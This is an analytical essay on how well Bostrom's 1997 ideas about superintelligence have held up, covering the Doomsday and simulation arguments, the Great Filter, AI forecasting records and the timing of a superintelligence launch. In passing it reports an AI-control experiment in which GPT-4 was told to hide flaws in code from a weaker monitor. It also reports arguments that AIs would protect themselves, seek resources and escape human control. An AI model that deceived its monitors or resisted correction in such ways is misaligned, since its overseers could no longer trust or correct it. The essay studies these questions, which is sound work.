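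Vincent Müller, who ran the survey of AI experts with Bostrom, has since criticised the way people use the thesis. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), he and Michael Cannon argue that it is plausible only if intelligence means skill at reaching given goals. They think the claim that a superintelligence would escape human control requires a more general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on one's goals. The objection has some force against the essay, whose definition of superintelligence includes wisdom. A defender can reply that a machine might reflect on its goals and, judging by those same goals, find no reason to change them.

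Orthogonality also weakens one of the essay's suggestions. Bostrom supposes that all sufficiently advanced civilizations might come to behave alike, which he calls the strong convergence hypothesis. If there were a sound reason not to colonise space indiscriminately, every superintelligence might discover it. Each would then enforce restraint, or explain the reason so clearly that any government would agree. But if orthogonality is true, a superintelligence could understand the reason and not be moved by it. A paperclip maximiser could understand why colonisation would harm primitive civilizations and still send out probes to colonise space.

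The two ideas are logically compatible. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, and evolution or training might still give nearly all actual superintelligences similar goals. Superintelligences with different goals might also act alike for a practical reason that applies to almost any goal, such as the danger that self-replicating probes will mutate and attack their makers. But the practical reasons Bostrom listed in 2012 mostly favour expansion, and he had already pointed out in 1997 that a civilization can get more of whatever it values by colonising space. If advanced civilizations do converge, they seem more likely to colonise space than to hold back.

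### The Doomsday argument

The essay's first example of a philosophical problem with consequences for the future is the Doomsday argument, which Bostrom explains with two urns. One holds ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you don't know which is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is 1 in 10 if the urn holds ten balls and 1 in a million if it holds a million. You began with even odds, so Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the probability that the left urn holds ten balls:

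(1/10) ÷ (1/10 + 1/1,000,000) = 0.99999

In the doomsday argument, people in order of birth take the place of the balls. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. Suppose that the total number of humans who will ever live is either 100 billion or 100 trillion, and that you initially give the smaller total a 1% chance. Your birth rank is 1,000 times more likely if the total is smaller, so the odds move from 1:99 to 1,000:99. The probability of the smaller total, and so of early extinction, rises from 1% to 91%.

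Critics of the doomsday argument accept its arithmetic but dispute whether we may treat ourselves as randomly drawn from a group of people, and which group to use. Bostrom concluded in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) that the argument is inconclusive, because nothing compels us to choose the group it depends on. If the group leaves out people who know they live much later than we do, our early birth rank is no evidence about how many of them there will be.

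Another reply goes back to Dennis Dieks, whose 1992 paper is among the essay's references. On this view, your existence is evidence for a larger total, because a larger total gives you more chances to exist. In the example, this multiplies the odds of the larger total by 1,000, which exactly cancels the shift toward the smaller total. Bostrom rejects the reply because it would let a philosopher conclude, without any experiment, that a physical theory is almost certainly true if it implies vastly more observers than its rival.

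Bostrom (2008), in *The doomsday argument*, still reported that nobody had found a simple or trivial flaw in the argument. That makes it a good puzzle, but anyone who accepts his verdict that it is inconclusive has no reason to raise their estimate of extinction risk because of it.

### Simulated worlds

In 1997 Bostrom wrote that he knew of no good reason why anyone would simulate our universe. For the sake of argument, he supposed that "hacker-gods" might do so out of curiosity or as art. If they had unlimited computing power, he reasoned, they would presumably also simulate many irregular worlds, in which a table might fly into the air without a cause. It would then be surprising to find ourselves in a regular one. He suggested that regular worlds might take less computing power to run, but his reasoning did not yield a probability that our universe is simulated.

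His paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) replaces the guesses about motives with a count of observers. It assumes that a simulated brain can be conscious. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power. Let *q* be the fraction of those posthuman civilizations that are interested in simulating people like their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of such simulations that each interested civilization runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history up to the posthuman stage, the fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is:

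*pqN* ÷ (*pqN* + 1)

Suppose that one civilization in 100 reaches the posthuman stage, that one in 100 of those is interested, and that each interested civilization runs a million simulations. Then *pqN* is 100, and 99% of people like us live in simulations. *N* could be far larger. Bostrom estimated that simulating the whole mental history of humankind would take at most about 10³⁶ operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10⁴² a second. He concluded that at least one of these statements is true:

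- Almost no civilizations at our level reach the posthuman stage.
- Almost no posthuman civilizations run many simulations of people like their ancestors.
- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The lack of a motive for simulating us, which came up in the 1997 essay, has become the second possibility in the later simulation argument. If posthumans have no good reason to simulate us, *q* may be close to zero and we may be living in the original world. But practically every posthuman civilization would have to lack the interest or the permission, and Bostrom noted that this would require strong convergence among them. The essay had introduced the convergence hypothesis to explain the absence of aliens, and it became one of the ways to avoid the conclusion that we are simulated.

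In 2011 Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki reported a mistake in the averaging. Civilizations that go on to run simulations might have had much smaller early populations than civilizations that die out, so most people could be real even if *pqN* is large. They proposed two repairs that preserve the conclusion. That conclusion has always been that one of the three statements is true, not that we live in a simulation. In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's confidence roughly evenly among the three.

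### The Great Filter and life on Mars

A few months before Bostrom wrote the first version of the essay, NASA announced possible traces of life in a meteorite from Mars. He asked what would follow if life had begun there independently. Life would then presumably be common, since he put the number of habitable planets at about 10¹⁰ in our galaxy and 10²⁰ in the visible universe. He combined this with four further claims:

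1. Primitive life has a significant chance of evolving into a civilization like ours.
2. Such a civilization, if it prospers for a few hundred more years, will probably be able to build self-replicating space probes.
3. It has a significant chance of using them to colonise space.
4. We would notice if the colonisers passed through our part of the galaxy.

Together the four claims imply that we should have seen colonisers. We haven't, so Bostrom gave a probability above 0.99 that at least one of them would be false if life had begun independently on Mars. The second claim concerns our own future. It could fail if practically every civilization destroys itself, perhaps with the same nanotechnology that would let it build the probes.

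Finding life on Mars would therefore be bad news, as Bostrom argued outright in *Where Are They?* (2008), because we could no longer take comfort in explaining the absence of signs of other civilizations by supposing that life rarely starts. Suppose you think the Great Filter is equally likely to lie in the origin of life, in later evolution or in our future. If a discovery on Mars shows that life starts easily, the probability that the filter lies in our future rises from one third to one half.

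*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, challenges the assumption that the lack of evidence for aliens needs a special explanation. People often estimate the number of alien civilizations by multiplying best guesses for the factors it depends on. The paper gives a simplified example with nine factors, each between 0 and 0.2, and a galaxy of 100 billion stars. A best guess of 0.1 for every factor gives 10¹¹ × 0.1⁹ = 100 civilizations. But if you draw each factor at random from its range and repeat this many times, about a fifth of the simulated galaxies have no civilizations, because a few very small factors can make the product tiny.

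The real uncertainties are much wider, especially about how often life begins. Allowing for them, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy between 53% and 99.6%, and in the visible universe between 39% and 85%. The silence is then not very surprising, and it is only weak evidence about our future, since the likeliest explanation is that some early step is extremely rare. This weakens Bostrom's claim that studying the filter would have direct consequences for our chances of surviving the next century. Life on Mars would still be just as worrying, because the reassurance depends largely on the possibility that life hardly ever begins, and a second, independent origin so close to us would make that very hard to believe.

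The meteorite no longer offers much evidence of life on Mars. Andrew Steele and colleagues reported in 2022 that reactions between water and rock could account for its organic compounds. A better candidate is a mudstone that NASA's Perseverance rover drilled in 2024. In *Nature* in September 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues described organic carbon in the rock alongside the minerals vivianite and greigite, which microbes on Earth often help to form. Chemistry without life can also produce both minerals. Deciding between the explanations will probably require laboratories on Earth, and the sample is still on Mars. Even proof that microbes had lived there would not settle Bostrom's question, because meteorites have travelled between the two planets and could have carried life from one to the other.

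## Have philosophers proved useful at predicting technology?

Bostrom wanted philosophers to study future technology so that people could make better decisions about it. Philosophers could help by raising important questions early or by giving accurate probabilities. They have done well at raising questions, although they share the credit with computer scientists and self-taught outsiders. There is much less evidence that they are good at giving accurate probabilities.

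### Raising questions early

In 1997 Bostrom wrote that a "philosophy of superintelligence" had "yet to be founded", and he suggested about twenty questions for it. He asked whether people could program a superintelligence to be good, or whether fixed rules would conflict with its flexible thinking. He also asked whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions against manipulation, and whether people could use one superintelligence to control another. Researchers now work on versions of all three questions. In 2023, for example, Redwood Research had GPT-3.5 check code written by the more capable GPT-4, which had been instructed to hide flaws in the code. Some of his other questions, such as whether superintelligences would take an interest in religion, have led to nothing so far.

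Bostrom got the chance to found the discipline himself in 2005, when he became the first director of the Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. In the essay he had imagined individual polymaths, but the institute relied on teams, and many of their members were not philosophers. Its publications include a study of how well government measures slowed COVID-19 and papers on the safety of reinforcement learning. Its former researchers include Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who went on to Google DeepMind, and Jan Leike, a computer scientist who later led safety teams at OpenAI and Anthropic.

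Oxford closed the institute in April 2024. By the institute's own account, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring in 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Al-Sibai reports that Bostrom called this "death by bureaucracy". She also mentions a racist email he wrote in the 1990s, which came to light in 2023, but the freeze had begun more than two years earlier. In 1997 Bostrom had thought a philosophy department was the natural home for such work, and his own department housed the institute for 19 years before giving it up.

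Bostrom's 2014 book reached people academic philosophers seldom reach. His home page quotes praise from Sam Altman, Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. Bostrom chose these endorsements himself, so they show who read the book, not whether it was right. Luke Muehlhauser's (2015) list of replies to sceptics, *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, is better evidence of the book's influence because it starts the "modern" discussion at the book's release, though he calls the cut-off somewhat arbitrary. In January 2015 Musk gave $10 million for research on AI safety. That December he and Altman helped found OpenAI, so the book may also have encouraged the race it warned about. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as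 the only people who can make it safe.

The field has grown quickly since then. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Nearly half of the 2025 group did non-technical work such as policy. Academic philosophers have joined in too. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne debate "survival stories", the ways in which humanity might escape destruction by AI. Scientific barriers or a ban might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful. Or AI might become powerful and leave us alive, because its goals are harmless or because we can detect and disable dangerous systems. The three philosophers doubt that alignment will work, partly because they think AIs are likely to form goals that conflict with ours, while their critics defend alignment.

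AI companies now employ philosophers as well. Amanda Askell, whose doctoral thesis was on infinite ethics, led the writing of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. It sets out the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, wrote parts of it. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at Google DeepMind, works on the ethics of AI assistants. These jobs show that philosophy is useful to people who build AI, but they are mostly about how a model should behave, rather than the forecasting Bostrom had asked for.

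Without Bostrom, the same worries about superintelligence would probably have reached the heads of AI companies, perhaps some years later. The statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never went to university, co-founded an institute devoted to superintelligence in 2000. In 2008 Steve Omohundro, whose background is in mathematics and machine learning, published the argument that most AIs would seek resources and protect themselves, four years before Bostrom's version. Bostrom's main contribution was to assemble such ideas, tighten the arguments and make them respectable. He doesn't think people made good use of the warning. He writes on his home page that we mostly spent the years since the book "on the couch munching potato chips".

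### Two philosophers among five famous predictions

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) studied five well-known predictions, two of them by philosophers. For each, they picked out the claims that events could prove wrong, looked for hidden assumptions and asked how reliable the prediction would have seemed at the time.

Hubert Dreyfus attacked AI research in his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI*. Although he had no background in the field, he saw that it went through cycles of early success, grand claims and disappointment, and that computers would have great trouble with ambiguous language and with context. Armstrong and his co-authors call this astoundingly prescient. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, who included some of the best computer scientists alive, had wrongly expected significant progress on such problems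 in one summer.

Dreyfus then went too far by suggesting that digital computers were nearing their limits and that intelligent machines would need some other kind of hardware. Today's language models run on digital chips and cope well with ambiguity. His paper would have been an excellent guide to funding AI in 1965 but a poor one in 2010. It also had little effect, partly because the people he needed to persuade were the ones he had compared to alchemists.

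John Searle's case is weaker. In his "Chinese room" thought experiment of 1980, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions so well that his replies seem to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He set no limit on what a program could do, so Armstrong and colleagues had to extract predictions from the intuitions behind the argument:

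- Philosophical progress on the gap between symbols and meaning may help people design better AI.
- AI based on manipulating labelled symbols will fail, because its builders mistake the labels for understanding.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components will do better than one that copies the mind's functions in a program.

They judged the first two correct, citing the move away from symbolic AI, and the third too early to call. The move supports the second prediction but hardly the first, since engineers made it with more data and faster computers, not a better theory of meaning. The third now looks wrong. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5, which runs on ordinary chips, for the human 73% of the time. Searle might also have rejected all three predictions. And correct predictions are easier to find in an old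 paper when you know what happened next.

Philosophers seem no worse at this than other people who have predicted AI. Armstrong and colleagues also examined 95 predictions, made between 1950 and 2012, of when AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, a range that Bostrom's 40 years at least avoided. Experts' dates were about as scattered as everyone else's, with a standard deviation of 26 years against 27. Judgement improves with quick, clear feedback, which nobody forecasting AI over decades gets. The inventor Ray Kurzweil did fairly well with a simpler method, extrapolating trends in computing. Nine volunteers assessed the 172 predictions he had made in 1999 for 2009, and 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". In reviews he commissioned himself, Kurzweil scored 102 out of 108.

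Armstrong worked at Bostrom's institute, and the paper's acknowledgements include both the institute and Bostrom. I doubt these ties affected the verdicts on Dreyfus and Searle, because neither shared the institute's outlook.

It matters more for the fifth case, Omohundro's argument, which is close to Bostrom's own. Armstrong and colleagues found that AIs could well develop the drives Omohundro described, but that showing they probably would requires further assumptions. They also counted the repeated failure of critics' quick rebuttals in the argument's favour, although it was the argument's proponents who found the flaws in those rebuttals.

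### Tournaments, scenarios and markets

Forecasting tournaments give a fairer test, because everyone answers the same questions with numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records on short-range questions) and 80 experts made, debated and revised predictions. The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

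Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave 24.6%. The experts were closer, but the organisers found no link between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so the results don't show whose extinction estimate to trust. The organisers also didn't score philosophers as a separate group.

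The most impressive forecast by somebody with philosophical training is probably Daniel Kokotajlo's. He had left a doctorate in philosophy to work on AI forecasting, and in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story. He foresaw widespread chatbots, models that reason through intermediate steps, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports. But he expected AI to master the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, three years later than it did, and he overestimated how far propaganda and censorship would split the internet into ideological zones. His success may owe more to years of following machine learning closely than to philosophy. According to Patel, he expects superintelligence in 2027, which will be a harder test of his forecasting.

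Toby Ord, also a philosopher, argued in 2026 for "broad timelines". He thinks the evidence is too weak to show precisely when AI will transform the world, so people should spread their probabilities over decades and choose plans that work whether it comes early or late. Because his forecast covers such a wide range, it is much harder to refute than Kokotajlo's but also less informative. Kokotajlo's forecast will have been the more useful guide if superintelligence arrives next year, but if it takes until 2045, Ord's advice will have kept people from basing all their plans on one date.

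Bostrom himself praised Hanson's "Idea Futures", a method that needs no polymaths. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if a disputed claim turns out to be true. A price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%, and anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. Hanson and others started a play-money version in 1994. In 2025, people traded tens of billions of dollars on the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket, much of it on sport and politics.

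Such markets work best when the answer comes soon. Suppose a contract pays $1 if superintelligence arrives within 40 years, and a trader thinks this 60% likely. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, $1 in 40 years is worth only 21 cents today, so she should pay no more than about 12 cents. Someone who read that price as a probability would take her estimate to be 12%, not 60%. Organisers can fix this by investing the traders' stakes until the contract pays out. This doesn't help with bets on human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect if it happened.

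AI forecasters face the same limit, because people can only measure their skill on questions that have already been settled, usually within months. On ForecastBench, an ongoing test, the best language model had a Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The organisers calculated that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026 if the trend continued. Even a model that beats every human on such questions may be no better than Bostrom was at forecasting 40 years ahead.

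### Do we need predictions at all?

Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, writing about nanotechnology, argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, the capacity to learn from experience, attention to the present and institutions that can adapt, but "does not require accurate prediction". Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, replies that all four depend on prediction. Experience is useful only if its lessons will still apply, for instance, and we have to predict which institutions will adapt well. He adds that predictability is a matter of degree and does not always fall as we look further ahead. For example, you may not know where a traveller will be in an hour but be sure that she will have arrived in five.

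This shows that preparation needs some predictions, but not that it needs dates. In their November 2026 debate, for example, Kokotajlo and the more cautious Ege Erdil disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion was before 2029, but Patel reports that both thought the chance was high enough for civilization to need a plan. A rough probability was enough for that conclusion, though choosing between a two-year plan and a twenty-year plan would require a better estimate.

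The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had a different worry, that clever people can reason from plausible premises to absurd conclusions. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), published on his site Idle Words, he recalled that physicists at Los Alamos had checked whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. They could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well, but nobody has comparable laws for superintelligence. Cegłowski set out six premises behind Bostrom's argument. Even if each is 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all six are true is only 53%.

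The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, addressed Cegłowski's objections to the premises and his broader suspicions in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The premises are the right thing to argue about, because an idea's appeal to a certain kind of person is a reason to check it carefully but doesn't show which step is wrong. A 53% chance of a disaster would be more than enough reason to prepare for it.

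Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar complaint in 2026, writing that people who don't build AI every day misjudge "how easy it is for clean-sounding stories to end up being wrong". The mathematical statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that this is partly an appeal to authority. He argues that if laboratory work has taught Amodei why the theoretical arguments for danger fail, Amodei should explain what he learned. Haggstrom is right that experience alone doesn't refute an argument, but Dreyfus's mistake about digital computers is the kind of error Amodei has in mind.

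### Philosophy with a deadline

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), under the heading "Philosophy with a deadline", Bostrom argued that the value of a discovery lies in having it earlier than we otherwise would. He still expected superintelligent minds to take over most of the eternal questions, so he asked philosophers for something more urgent than prediction, namely work on the questions that need answers before such minds exist.

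His 2026 working paper on when to launch superintelligence takes up one of these. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people alive now, and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

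(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the medicine. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

Waiting may still be better than launching at once, because safety research reduces the risk. If the risk is 20% today and a year's work would cut it to 18%, the chance of a successful launch rises from 80% to 82%, a gain of one part in 40. But someone who can expect 40 more years of life, at a constant death rate, has about a one in 40 chance of dying during that year, which cancels out the gain. The longest delays come when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it pointless.

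Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after the first human-level systems exist, when researchers can test them directly. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The best launch date also differs between people, since those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch.

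Haggstrom had once said that the 2014 book might prove the most important alarm bell since *Silent Spring*, but the new paper dismayed him. He objects that it leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about beyond their own well-being. He also thinks its framing lets Bostrom recommend haste and then, when challenged, say that he was only exploring one moral view. His main objection is that the paper does not address consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

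Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't consider this moral view correct or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complex view, and that it helps to study one part at a time. He also points out that governments do far more for living citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. In a preface, he warns readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that the companion analysis, which would aim to minimise existential risk, "might never get done". He has answered the charge that he changed sides, but not the charge about consent.

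Bostrom makes the paper's advice conditional on a goal, as he recommended in 1997. He guessed then that the choice of goal would often matter little, but here it matters enormously. He notes that his 2003 work showed that if we count everyone who might ever live, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.
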